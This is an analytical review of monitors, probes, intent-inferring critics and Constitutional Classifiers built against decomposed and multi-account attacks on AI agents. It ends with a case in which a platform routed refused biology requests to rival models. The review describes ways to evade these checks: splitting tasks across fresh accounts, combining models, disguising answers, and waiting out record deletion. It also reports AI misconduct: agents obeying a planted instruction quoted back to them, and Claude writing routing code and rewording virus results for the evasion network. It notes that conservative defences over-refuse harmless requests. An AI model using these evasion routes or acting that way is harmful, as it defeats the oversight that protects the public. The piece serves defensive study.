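Almost all the badly timed alarms came too early, and many were triggered by preparatory steps that did no direct harm. But the combined-intent monitor can raise an alarm on the user's request, one message before the agent commits to it. Pramod and colleagues count that as early, though it is arguably the best moment to stop an attack. When they adjusted for this, the monitor did about as well as the one that judged actions. The timing scores are somewhat inflated because the researchers chose the best threshold after seeing the results. Choosing it on separate data lowered Gemma's scores by about 12 percentage points on average.

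Another weakness was that, on most of the models tested, the monitors that judged actions still flagged 28% to 48% of sessions in which the agent declined the first harmful step. An alarm that ends the session interrupts someone whose request the agent had already turned down, but one that only adds a note to the account's history may be useful, since a person who makes several harmful requests may try again elsewhere.

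The monitor that judged the combined intent of the tasks also gave no protection against prompt injection. It ranked a harmful session above a harmless one only 52% of the time, about the same as chance. The monitor that judged the agent's actions did so 98.5% of the time. A provider worried about both threats would probably choose the monitor that judges actions, since its detection score on split-up tasks is less than two points lower.

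All of this comes from synthetic transcripts. A language model also marked the message where the harm began, and in a check of 40 transcripts, two models chose exactly the same message only 67.5% of the time.

### A hundred attacks in a million sessions

Suppose a provider handles a million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. A monitor with a 93% detection rate catches 93 of them. If it also wrongly flags 1% of the other 999,900 sessions, it raises 9,999 false alarms, so fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. Reviewing every alarm for five minutes would take about 840 hours.

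The 1% false-alarm rate is a generous assumption compared with the 10% limit in Pramod and colleagues' test. About half the sessions in their benchmark are harmful, so if a monitor caught 96% of attacks and wrongly flagged 10% of harmless sessions, about nine in ten of its alarms would be real. In the million sessions, the same monitor would raise nearly 100,000 false alarms, and only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. For this reason, Pramod and colleagues avoid any measure that depends on how common attacks are in the test.

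For half of its alarms to be real, a monitor that catches 93% of attacks could wrongly flag only about one legitimate session in 10,750. No monitor described here has a false alarm rate close to that. A provider can instead pass the alarms to a slower, more careful check. If that check keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones, 84 real and 100 false alarms remain, which a small team could review. This assumes that the two checks make different mistakes. If a legitimate security test looks like an attack to the first check, it may well look like one to the second too.

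How a system responds to an alarm matters as much as how accurate the alarm is. Closing 9,999 honest accounts to stop 93 attackers would be unacceptable, but asking all 10,092 flagged users to confirm one risky action before the agent performs it might be tolerable.

### When the steps share no conversation

Both DecomposedHarm and the monitors tested on it assume that the attacker sends every step in the same conversation. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) drops this assumption. Its benchmark, DecompBench, has 253 harmful tasks in a simulated company with databases, file storage, messaging and software repositories. The researchers designed each task to be split into three to nine individually harmless steps. They cleared the agent's conversation after every step to imitate an attacker who uses a new account each time, so only the changes the agent had already made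 to the company's systems linked one step to the next.

Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the tasks when they received the whole task at once. When the researchers split the tasks into steps, these agents refused a step in only 6% to 17% of the tasks. The share of attacks they fully completed rose from at most 3% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh agent, Qwen3-Coder-30B, refused few tasks even when it received them whole, and its success rate rose from 16% to 32%.

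When a split attack failed, the agent had usually made a mistake rather than refused. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer of the split attacks than smaller models from the same companies did. Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this difference to overthinking.

The steps in DecompBench are also better disguised than those in DecomposedHarm. Three safety classifiers, each shown one step at a time, labelled about 97% of the steps harmless. Kothamasu and colleagues didn't test a sequential monitor, but one that starts afresh with each conversation would receive only one step each time and couldn't combine evidence across steps. The 93% therefore applies to attackers who stay in one conversation, and they can easily open a new one.

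An attacker can also divide the work between models. *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models* (Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, 2025; first released in 2024) showed that combining models can produce harmful results, such as hacking scripts and manipulative tweets, at much higher rates than any of the models alone. A capable model with strong refusals can do the difficult but harmless parts, while a weaker model that rarely refuses does the rest. Even a provider that monitored the capable model perfectly would see only ordinary work, because that model never produces anything malicious.

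Kothamasu and colleagues' results suggest why an attacker would divide a task. They gave the undivided tasks to a small Llama model with its refusals removed, and it completed none of them even though it refused none.

### Linking a user's sessions

A provider can recover some of the lost evidence by remembering what each user asked in earlier sessions. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) tested this on biology questions that strong models refuse and weak models can't answer.

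The first test used Llama Guard 3 to check requests one at a time. It ranked a step from a harmful question above a step from an acceptable one 60% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Training it on examples of the same attack raised the rate to 76%.

The next monitor tested was a classifier given the user's most recent requests. It worked when many of those requests were harmful, but failed when the attacker added enough harmless ones. If the classifier sees only the last 100 requests, an attacker can hide five harmful steps by following them with 100 harmless requests.

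The better method keeps the 30 requests that looked most suspicious, however old they are. Llama-3-70B had an 86% chance of ranking a harmful user above a harmless one when it read this list, compared with 71% without the list. Dilution still caused many more false alarms. One likely reason is that anyone who makes 400 requests will have 30 that look odd out of context.

This defence assumes that the provider can connect all of an attacker's requests to one account. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can rotate accounts, but point out that each new account takes effort to set up and may require another payment method or identity check. Frequent switching can also look suspicious.

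### Linking sessions from different accounts

In *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026), Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built a monitor for attackers who rotate accounts. They found that an ordinary monitor caught essentially every attack confined to one conversation, but only 20% of those spread over several accounts.

Their monitor starts by giving each request, along with its conversation so far, a suspicion score from 0 to 1. It converts the text into an embedding, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings near each other, and uses this to put the request in a group with similar work from other accounts. A language model then reads the most suspicious items in the group together if the new request scores high or if the group has collected enough suspicious material. With small details left out, the second condition is

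$$s_1 + s_2 + \dots + s_k > T$$

where $s_1$ to $s_k$ are the $k$ highest scores in the group and $T$ is a threshold. Suppose $k$ is 4 and $T$ is 1.5. Four accounts with one request each at 0.4 add up to 1.6, which triggers the joint reading, although a monitor that acts only on scores above 0.8 would have ignored all four. Few requests reach this stage, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

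The researchers hid attacks on hacking exercises among ordinary coding and web conversations:

| Harmless conversations for each malicious one | Monitor | Attack campaigns caught | Harmless conversations wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Ordinary | 75% | 2.7% |
| 10 | Linking accounts | 81–87% | 2.4–3.1% |
| 100 | Ordinary | 55% | 1.5% |
| 100 | Linking accounts | 66% | 1.5% |

Linking accounts helped in both conditions, but less than one might expect from the 20% figure, because the ordinary monitor did much better in this test. A campaign counted as caught if the monitor refused even one of its harmful requests, so an attacker might still have completed some of the work.

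A ratio of 100 harmless conversations to each malicious one is still far below the 10,000 in the example above, and the researchers found that the advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows. If one conversation in 10,000 is malicious, wrongly refusing 1.5% of the harmless ones would interrupt about 15,000 harmless conversations in every million.

Six people then spent two months attacking successive versions of the monitor with full knowledge of how it worked. They found that superficial changes could scatter related requests across neighbouring groups, and that ambiguous material stayed in memory too long and caused false alarms. The researchers changed the design to address both problems. They also found that the monitor caught ordinary jailbreaks more often as related attempts accumulated, because people reuse variations of the same trick under different accounts. They accept that an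 attacker who puts enough effort into disguising the steps can still get some through.

### Tracking where files came from

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *Context-Fractured Decomposition Attacks on Tool-Using LLM Agents* that harm can also pass from one session to another through saved files whose origin nobody tracks.

A defender can respond by attaching a history to each file that records which session and account created it, what the user had asked for, and which earlier files it draws on. Suppose one session exports a list of employees, another drafts a message that claims to come from the IT department, and a third opens both files and sends the message to everyone on the list. The third session looks like a routine mailing on its own. The histories let the monitor read all three requests together, even if they came from different accounts. This is similar to how CaMeL tracks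 untrusted data, except that the history has to be kept after the session ends.

This would suit a setting like DecompBench, where the company under attack controls the systems that store the files. It would help a model provider less, because an attacker can download a file and upload it again from another account without its history. The provider could recognise an identical copy by its hash, but not an edited one. Histories also spread quickly in a shared folder. If every report draws on the same customer database, the monitor will connect hundreds of otherwise unconnected employees and have to decide which connections matter.

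### What honest users give up

Pramod and colleagues call a monitor "a surveillance mechanism over user interactions". A monitor that checks one conversation at a time doesn't need to keep it after it ends. To link sessions, the provider has to keep people's requests, or something derived from them, and compare them later. The provider could store scores and embeddings instead of the text, but the monitor needs the text to judge what the steps would accomplish together.

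A list of someone's 30 most suspicious requests is also an unusually sensitive record. For an honest user, it might contain questions about a medical condition, a legal problem or a security flaw at work, without the conversations that would explain them. If accounts are linked, a person's request can also come under review partly because strangers asked for something similar. Security researchers and journalists who investigate crime would probably face such reviews more often than other users.

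The measured benefit of linking accounts is moderate. With 100 harmless conversations for each malicious one, it caught about 11 more campaigns in every 100. That could justify the intrusion for attacks on hospitals or work on biological weapons, where one missed campaign might do enormous damage. The intrusion is much harder to justify for minor fraud or spam. A provider could limit linking to the most dangerous subjects, delete the records after a fixed time, and let employees read them only after a second automated check confirms the alarm. Each limit gives attackers some opportunity to avoid detection. For example, if the provider deletes records after 30 days, an attacker can wait 31 days between steps.

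Linking also works only within a single company. To catch an attacker who divides the work between two providers' models, the providers would have to share information about their users, including honest users they had wrongly flagged.

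## Models trained to infer what the user is after

A sequential monitor judges a conversation from outside the agent. Two experiments from 2026 instead try to detect harmful goals from inside the model that does the work. One has a chat model write down guesses about the user's goal before it answers, and the other reads an agent's internal activations as a task unfolds. Wei, Niu and colleagues (2026) found in *The Trojan Knowledge* that current models often fail to combine clues spread across a conversation, so showing a model the whole conversation isn't enough.

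### Guessing the goal before answering

In *Robust Critics*, Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham (2026) treat the user's goal as something hidden that the model has to estimate from the conversation. If $s$ is the conversation so far, $z$ a possible intent and $a$ a reply, then

$$P(a \mid s) = \sum_{z} P(z \mid s)\, P(a \mid s, z)$$

For each intent, the formula multiplies the probability of that intent given the conversation by the probability of the reply given the conversation and that intent. It then adds up the results.

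Suppose someone asks how to reset a forgotten laptop password, and the model considers only two intents and two replies:

| Possible intent | Chance of this intent | Chance of explaining | Chance of declining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Get back into their own laptop | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| Get into someone else's laptop | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

The chance that the model explains is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and the chance that it declines is 0.26. If the user then asks how to keep the owner from noticing, the chance that the intent is innocent might drop from 0.8 to 0.3. The chance of an explanation would then fall to 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34, even though the model would still respond to each intent as before.

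A real model can't add up every possible intent, so it writes five guesses in ordinary language, picks one and answers based on it. The pick is partly random, so an attacker who gets a refusal has a reason to start again. If each attempt has a 0.34 chance of producing an explanation, three attempts would produce at least one 71% of the time.

### Training a critic to rank the guesses

Belaire and colleagues leave the language model unchanged and train a small add-on called a critic. It predicts how well the conversation will go if the model acts on a given guess. For training, a second language model plays the user. It receives a question from a public dataset as its goal and works towards it over several turns, and the dataset's label determines whether this user counts as benign or adversarial. Each reply earns one point for being safe and another for helping a benign user:

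| Simulated user | Model helps | Model refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 2 | 1 |
| Adversarial | 0 | 1 |

A model that always refuses earns one point per turn. To do better, it has to help benign users without helping adversarial ones.

The critic also counts future points, since a harmless reply now can lead to a harmful one later. After each turn, training moves the critic's prediction towards the points just earned plus 0.99 times the value it predicts for the next turn. When the model is in use, a guess that scores 2 is chosen over one that scores 1 about 73% of the time. Another critic then helps choose among five replies, based on how much each word contributes to the reward.

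A "robust" version also compares each guess with the worst of the five, to avoid relying on guesses that work well only if the user is honest. The published formula for this seems to contain a sign error. In a conversation with one turn left, it gives a guess with reward $r$ a score of

$$0.2\,r - 0.8\,(r - r_{\min}) = -0.6\,r + 0.8\,r_{\min}$$

The lowest reward, $r_{\min}$, is the same for all five guesses, so this formula would favour the worst guess. The results below suggest that the code does something else.

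### Fewer attacks, but still about a third

The researchers tested their method on simulated conversations with both kinds of user. In the table, attack success is the share of adversarial conversations in which the defence failed, and helpfulness is the share of benign requests that the model answered correctly and safely.

| System | Attack success, medical | Helpfulness, medical | Attack success, general | Helpfulness, general |
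|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust critics | 37.5% | 95.0% | 31.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-4o with no added defence | 95.0% | 90.0% | 55.0% | 99.0% |
| CAT (trained against attacks) | 35.0% | 80.0% | 70.0% | 65.0% |
| DCR (trained to over-refuse less) | 82.7% | 82.8% | 76.8% | 93.1% |
| TPO (revises its answers) | 86.0% | 95.0% | 40.0% | 90.0% |
| SmoothLLM (disrupts attack wording) | 98.0% | 45.0% | 44.0% | 20.0% |

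CAT stopped slightly more attacks on the medical questions but helped far fewer honest users. On HarmBench, a set of openly harmful requests, attacks succeeded 31.9% of the time against the robust critics and 51.0% against the best other system.

The critics in this table worked with Zephyr-7B, a small open-weight model. The comparison doesn't include Zephyr without a defence, so it can't show how much the critics added. The researchers also added the same kind of critics to GPT-5.4-mini, which is a more informative test. Attack success fell from 54.1% to 24.5% on the medical questions and from 51.7% to 28.7% on the general ones. Helpfulness fell by 2.8 points on the medical questions and rose by half a point on the general ones. Longer reasoning alone lowered attack success by only 4.1 and 2.5 points.

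These were conversations without tools, and a language model played every user. An agent might do worse, since models refuse less often when they have tools.

*TRACE* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2026) trains similar reasoning into the model itself. It teaches Llama-3.1-8B to consider an innocent and a hostile reading of the conversation before each reply. The model then rates the chance of a jailbreak and decides whether to answer, answer cautiously or decline. Across seven tests, attacks succeeded 14.5% of the time on average, compared with 74.9% for the original model and 31.4% for the best competing defence. The trained model complied with 93.3% of the requests in tests of over-refusal.

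### Reading an agent's activations during a task

Developers increasingly monitor agents with probes, small programs that read a model's activations, according to *Prompted to Discriminate* (2026). A probe uses calculations the model has already made, so no second model has to reread the conversation. In *Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a probe to detect harm that builds up over several steps.

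Their detector, DART, records the agent's activations each time a new user message or tool result arrives. It measures how far the activations have moved along a "safety direction", which the researchers find by comparing average movements in harmful and harmless tasks, much as others find the refusal direction. If $h_i$ is the list of activations before item $i$ arrives and $u$ is the safety direction, the running total is

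$$A_t = \sum_{i=0}^{t} (h_{i+1} - h_i) \cdot u = (h_{t+1} - h_0) \cdot u$$

Four movements of 1, 2, 0 and 3 add up to 6, which crosses a threshold of 5 even though no single movement does.

Ordinary work also moves the activations, which can hide an attack. If three harmless steps contribute −2 each and a malicious one contributes 5, the total ends at −1, lower than where it started. Wang and colleagues therefore remove the average movement in harmless tasks, and the main ways those movements vary, from the safety direction. Harmless steps then contribute little to the total, so the malicious step is easier to detect.

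They tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters on two collections of agent tasks. MT-AgentRisk splits each harmful task into about three requests that are acceptable on their own, and pairs the task with a harmless conversation that uses the same tools. ASEval plants malicious instructions in otherwise ordinary tasks. On average, about two of the seven items in an attack are malicious.

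The researchers report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen harmful task scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. If three harmful tasks score 9, 6 and 3, and three harmless ones score 5, 2 and 1, the harmful task scores higher in eight of the nine pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

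| Range across the six models | MT-AgentRisk | ASEval |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC before correcting for ordinary movement | 0.991–1.000 | 0.573–0.712 |
| AUROC after the correction | 0.998–1.000 | 0.897–0.979 |
| Attacks caught | 100% | 60–85% |
| Harmless tasks wrongly flagged | 0–28% | 0% |

A high AUROC doesn't guarantee few false positives, because it measures only ranking, while false positives also depend on the threshold. Mistral-24B had an AUROC of 1.000 on MT-AgentRisk but also the highest false positive rate, 28%. The researchers had set the threshold on other harmless tasks, aiming for a rate of 10%.

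Each model was tested on only 40 harmful and 40 harmless tasks per collection, so the percentages could easily be off by 13 points. A model that raised no false alarms on 40 harmless tasks could still have a true false-alarm rate of about 7%, which is far too high for a service where nearly all users are honest. Some other tests, on planted instructions, used only ten tasks of each kind.

When the total crosses the threshold, DART adds a reminder that quotes the most suspicious item and tells the agent how to treat it. The average attack success rate fell from 84% to 25% on MT-AgentRisk and from 97% to 52% on ASEval. An attack counted as stopped if the agent's final response was a refusal, but Cartagena and Teixeira found that agents sometimes refuse after making the forbidden call.

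DART flagged every attack in MT-AgentRisk, so the attacks that still succeeded did so because agents ignored the reminder. In a separate test with 15 flagged tasks, the reminder raised the attack success rate against Qwen3-8B from 33% to 87%, apparently because the model treated the planted instruction quoted in the reminder as a new order. Replacing the suspicious text with a notice that it had been withheld stopped all 15 attacks.

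### Is a preparatory step harmful?

Training a detector to judge individual steps requires deciding which steps are harmful. Creating an empty script is harmless by itself, but it may be the first step in a plan to fill the script with destructive code. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) faced this problem in *Agent MechSuits* when they labelled the work of agents that type commands into a terminal.

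Luo and colleagues label a step in a malicious task harmful only if it directly carries out, writes or triggers something unsafe. Labeling every step harmful would teach the detector to flag ordinary commands, and it couldn't show a developer when to intervene. Treating preparation as harmless has a drawback too, because the labels then understate the danger of the plan. The researchers warn that the other steps in a malicious task aren't necessarily free of risk.

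The probe classified 95% to 99% of the steps correctly, depending on the model. But the test left out the preparatory steps in malicious tasks, and these are the hardest to label. The only steps it used from those tasks were clearly harmful ones and refusals.

They also tested whether the same probe could give early warning by flagging the step just before a harmful one. It caught 12 of 13 such steps for Llama-3.1-8B and 30 of 31 for Qwen-2.5-7B. These sets contained no harmless examples, so a detector that flagged everything would have scored 100%. The scores also depend on how the steps are labeled, because flagging a harmless-looking preparatory step counts as a success here but would be a false alarm if the detector had to judge only what the agent was doing at that moment.

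Which commands to label as harmful depends on what happens after an alarm. A system that blocks commands should generally wait for one that does damage, because blocking earlier steps would stop people from doing ordinary things like creating files. A system that only collects evidence can also count preparation, as long as it gives each step little weight.

### A plan's harm and a person's intent

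Belaire and colleagues describe their method as inferring the user's intent, but they label questions rather than people. Each simulated adversarial user is a language model instructed to obtain a particular answer. The critic therefore learns to recognise conversations heading towards a harmful request, which is useful but different from knowing what someone wants.

A fraudster might trick an honest clerk into asking an agent to change a supplier's bank details. The agent should still stop the payment if it can recognise the fraud. Someone planning a burglary might ask when a shop closes, which reveals nothing about the plan. An agent can sometimes recognise a harmful plan without knowing the user's motives, and it can also misjudge one despite understanding the user perfectly.

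The estimate $P(z \mid s)$ in *Robust Critics* also depends only on the conversation, so better training can't separate a security tester from an intruder who writes the same messages.

DART's signal is even less informative about motives. On constructed examples, a version trained to detect planted instructions flagged 100% of the malicious ones and 98% of harmless ones presented in the same way. It mostly detected that someone had inserted an instruction, although a weaker signal distinguished harmful goals from harmless ones. In a test where the agent chose an unsafe action without a planted instruction, the best AUROC for the more capable models was 0.65 to 0.71. Wang and colleagues also expect weak results on openly malicious requests, which they didn't test.

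*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (2026) found that whether a model refuses depends on its impression of the user as well as on the request. Attackers therefore have a reason to pose as someone trustworthy, as GTG-1002 did. A model is safer if it ignores its impression of the user when a plan would cause grave harm no matter who carried it out.

### What wrong guesses cost

A model that suspects a user has to decide how much suspicion justifies a refusal. Let $p$ be the chance that the user is malicious, $B$ the benefit of helping an honest user and $H$ the harm of helping a malicious one. Refusing is better when $pH$ is greater than $(1-p)B$, or

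$$p > \frac{B}{B + H}$$

If helping a malicious user does nine times as much harm as helping an innocent one does good, the model should refuse anyone with more than a 10% chance of being malicious. Even if its estimates are accurate, nine out of ten people just above that threshold are innocent. A model that overestimates the danger will refuse even more innocent people.

In experiments, DART reduced the share of harmless conversations that Mistral-24B finished without a refusal from 97.5% to 75%. Luo and colleagues' system, which alters the agent's activations when its probe raises an alarm, failed on 4% to 9% of the harmless tasks that the unprotected agents had completed. They also examined the mistakes of AGrail, a separate guardrail that uses GPT-4o. It often flagged agents for reading error logs, counting files or deleting files that the user had asked them to delete.

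Cruder defences can do worse. *When LLM Defenses Backfire* (2026) found that highly conservative defences often refuse safe requests, and one such defence made Gemma refuse more than half of a set of harmless questions that sound dangerous.

Models also misread what honest users say openly. *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't* (2026) reports that when a user suggests a change and then rejects it, the model may carry on as if the user still wanted it. A model could therefore treat a user as suspicious for mentioning a dangerous option only to rule it out.

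Limited help reduces the harm from a wrong guess, as it does with an unconfirmed security test. For example, the model could tell the person with the locked laptop how to prove ownership to the manufacturer.

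## Classifiers that read request and answer together, and a laboratory network that worked around them

Inferences about a user's purpose will sometimes be wrong, so a developer may prefer to block the most dangerous content no matter who asks for it. Anthropic does this for information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its Constitutional Classifiers read what users send to Claude and what Claude writes back, and stop the exchange if the content breaks a set of written rules. In May 2026, one of Anthropic's classifiers blocked a request for help with a grant application. The investigation that followed uncovered a network that sent refused requests to another company's model.

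### From written rules to trained classifiers

The "constitution" is a list of plain-language rules about which content is allowed. For example, Claude should help with college chemistry homework but not with making the most tightly controlled chemical weapons agents.

*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which introduced the method, describes using such rules to generate many artificial requests and answers, some harmless and some harmful. The researchers vary the style and language of these examples and train classifiers to tell the two kinds apart. They also include harmless queries from a contractor so that the classifiers would block fewer ordinary questions. When a new threat appears, the developer can rewrite the rules and generate new examples instead of waiting to collect real ones.

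The first version had one classifier that read the user's request and another that read Claude's answer as Claude wrote it. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the pair cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%, but increased computing costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

Anthropic worries most about universal jailbreaks, which work on most questions in a subject, because an attacker usually needs more than one answer. When Anthropic offered rewards for breaking the first version, participants found a universal jailbreak.

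These results come from more than one version of the system. According to Anthropic's summary, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), people spent thousands of hours attacking a prototype that refused too many harmless requests. The updated version, with the much lower refusal rate, did about as well in tests on artificial examples.

### Why the answer has to be read with the request

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) attacked the first design again and found two weaknesses. An attacker could scatter pieces of a harmful request through harmless material, which works like a decomposition attack inside a single message. An attacker could also get the model to disguise its answer so that it made sense only when read with the request.

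Cheating in an exam works in a similar way. A slip of paper that reads "B, D, A, C" means nothing by itself, and the question paper is harmless, but someone who sees both can tell that the slip is a list of answers. The two classifiers in the first design were like two people, one who saw only the question paper and one who saw only the slip.

Cunningham and colleagues replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier". It reads the request, then checks the answer alongside the request, in small batches as the model writes it. A request split into pieces is easier to detect this way because the model often puts the pieces back together in its answer. A disguise is easier to recognise because the classifier can also read the instructions that set it up. The exchange classifier used 50% more computing power than the old pair because a larger model now read the answers.

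These attacks also make the model less useful to the attacker. Claude Opus 4's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, fell from its normal 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under another. The researchers were not much reassured, because the gap between the two attacks suggests that someone could find a disguise that lowers the model's performance even less.

### A cheap check for everything and a stronger one for a few

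To reduce the cost, the researchers put a cheaper classifier in front of the stronger one. If the first check costs $c_1$ per exchange, the second costs $c_2$, and the first passes on a share $p$ of exchanges, the average cost is

$$c_1 + p\,c_2$$

In the first version of this cascade, the first classifier used about a third as much compute as the stronger second one and passed on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier uses 1 unit of compute per check, the cascade averages 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 units, less than half of what running the second classifier on everything would take. The first classifier can flag too much, because a false alarm leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

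The final system uses a probe for the first check. Like the detector DART, the probe reads activations that the model has already computed. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on a 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 calculations per token, while even a small separate classifier needs about 8 billion.

Training the probe was harder than it sounds. Each training example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to judge the answer while the model is still writing it. Two exchanges can start with the same harmless paragraph and only one turn harmful later. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate that shared paragraph as 50% likely to be harmful. The researchers therefore gave each position in the text a weight based on how suspicious the probe already found it:

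$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar z_t}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar z_{t'}}}$$

Here $\bar z_t$ is the probe's score at token $t$, averaged over 16 tokens so that one odd word can't trigger an alarm. If three positions score −2, −2 and 4, the last gets 99.5% of the weight. With this weighting, the harmless start of a harmful exchange has almost no effect on training, while a confident false alarm in a harmless exchange has a large effect.

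When the probe's score is high enough, a classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines their scores:

$$z = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

If the probe gives 2 and the classifier gives −3, the combined score is −0.25, so the classifier's score can outweigh a suspicious score from the probe. The combination caught more attacks than either part alone, partly because the probe and the classifier tended to make different mistakes.

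### What the red-teaming measured

Red-teamers looked for a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight prohibited questions. A language model graded each answer against a list of details. An answer counted as harmful if it scored at least half as high as an answer from an unprotected model. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on at least six of the eight questions.

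| System | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Attacks that answered all eight questions | Real queries refused | Relative computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 0.073% | 100 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 0.038% | 150 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0 | 0.036% | 27.8 |
| Final system with probe | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 0.050% | 3.5 |

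The red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system, and the one successful attack took 30 hours to find. Anthropic estimates that the system adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

The evidence that the later system needs less computation is much stronger than the evidence that it protects better. At the first system's rate, 198,000 attempts would have produced about 3.7 high-risk vulnerabilities. If the attempts were independent, chance alone would produce one or none about 12% of the time. They aren't independent, because people refine the same attack over many attempts. The systems also protected different models, and the researchers changed the questions and the rewards partway through the series.

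Anthropic's claim that nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system depends on how "universal jailbreak" is defined. The paper first defines it as a strategy that consistently works on a majority of questions. The successful attack worked on at least six of the eight questions, so it arguably qualifies. The claim holds if a universal jailbreak has to work on all eight.

The improvement in refusals is also smaller than the 87% drop Anthropic reports. That figure compares the new system's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% published for the original system. Cunningham and colleagues measured 0.073% for their own version of the older design, which makes the drop about a third. The two intermediate systems refused slightly less often than the final one.

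A rate of 0.05% is one query in 2,000, far below the false positive rates of the sequence monitors described earlier. However, these classifiers cover a narrow subject that most users never ask about. If one query in 1,000 concerned professional biology and all the refusals fell on those queries, an overall rate of 0.05% would mean that the system blocked half of them. The researchers found that the probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did.

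### Tests by outsiders

The reward programme found no universal jailbreaks for the two-stage cascade, but a footnote in the same paper reports that experts working outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes similar success by government testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), who found universal jailbreaks in several versions of the classifiers. One of these jailbreaks led Anthropic to redesign the system instead of patching a single flaw. The testers had help that an ordinary attacker wouldn't have, including internal documents, the classifiers' scores and unprotected versions of the models. Their success shows that the classifiers can fail, but it is weaker evidence of how often a customer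 could defeat them.

In February 2026, a month after the new paper, UK AISI reported universal jailbreaks against both Constitutional Classifiers and the classifier that screens requests to OpenAI's GPT-5. Two months earlier, the institute had reported that it could get past the safeguards of every system it tested but needed longer than before, according to UKTN's *AI safeguards ‘improving’ but still ‘vulnerable’, report finds* (2025).

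By June 2026, UK AISI, the US government and private testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards of a newer model, Claude Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says none had found a universal jailbreak for the model's cybersecurity safeguards, though Anthropic expected someone eventually would.

Testing before release depends on the developer's consent. Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, reports that Anthropic declined to let UK AISI test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release.

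### Wider safety margins in later versions

Anthropic set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless. It expected this safety margin to limit the harm from small failures, since an attacker who got slightly past the classifiers would still reach only low-risk material.

Amazon researchers soon got the model to identify software flaws that its safeguards should have kept it from looking for. The US government responded with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that the bypass allowed only routine defensive work, because several weaker models could find the same flaws. Anthropic retrained the classifier anyway. The new version blocked the technique more than 99% of the time but also flagged more harmless coding requests.

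The biology classifier was stricter still, and at launch it blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company narrowed it in August. Staff rewrote the constitution with expert advice, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. When the classifier blocks a request, Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology, answers instead. The update cut switches to Opus 5 by about 85%, although requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to it.

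The 85% figure measures convenience, and Anthropic did not publish a comparable figure for how many harmful requests the new classifier misses. The company says only that the classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research.

### The blocked grant application

Anthropic's September 2026 report on misuse describes what happened after the blocked request. The application proposed altering a virus in ways that might help develop vaccines and treatments but could also make the virus more dangerous. It described civilian researchers, but they planned to do the work at a military institute. Although the classifier had blocked every exchange connected with the application, Anthropic was still worried enough to investigate.

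Its investigators linked the request to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to language models. Many were virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions in countries where Anthropic doesn't offer its services. The platform sent their traffic through computers in the United States to get around this restriction. It also used a zero-data-retention service, which means the provider doesn't keep the content of conversations.

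Anthropic says the request would normally have gone through this platform, which suggests it arrived by another route. The platform's developers also used Claude for their own work, through resellers and fake accounts outside the zero-retention service, so the investigation may have depended partly on their carelessness. In their work with Claude, they described academic researchers as customers who disliked having their requests blocked.

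To please these customers, the developers built a fallback that sent requests Claude would refuse to a competitor's model.

Anthropic banned the accounts, worked with partners to shut down the relays, and shared its findings with the affected AI companies and with governments. The operator regained access within days. Within weeks, the developers were using consumer subscriptions under new identities, and the scientists were still reaching Claude through partner companies that kept no data.

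The developers also changed the platform to route biology requests to more permissive models. Before releasing the change, they ran a test that failed if a request Claude normally refuses reached Claude. Claude wrote much of this code, which the developers had presented as a way to deal with over-refusal. The description was partly true, which made it a good disguise. Software commonly tries a second model when the first one fails, and the code didn't have to mention viruses.

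The virus research also continued, and Claude helped edit some of the written results. These now described the changes to the virus as removing functions instead of adding them. Anthropic concluded that the project had gone beyond a funding proposal. Anthropic doesn't say the new description was false, so the change in wording is a reason for suspicion but doesn't prove deception.

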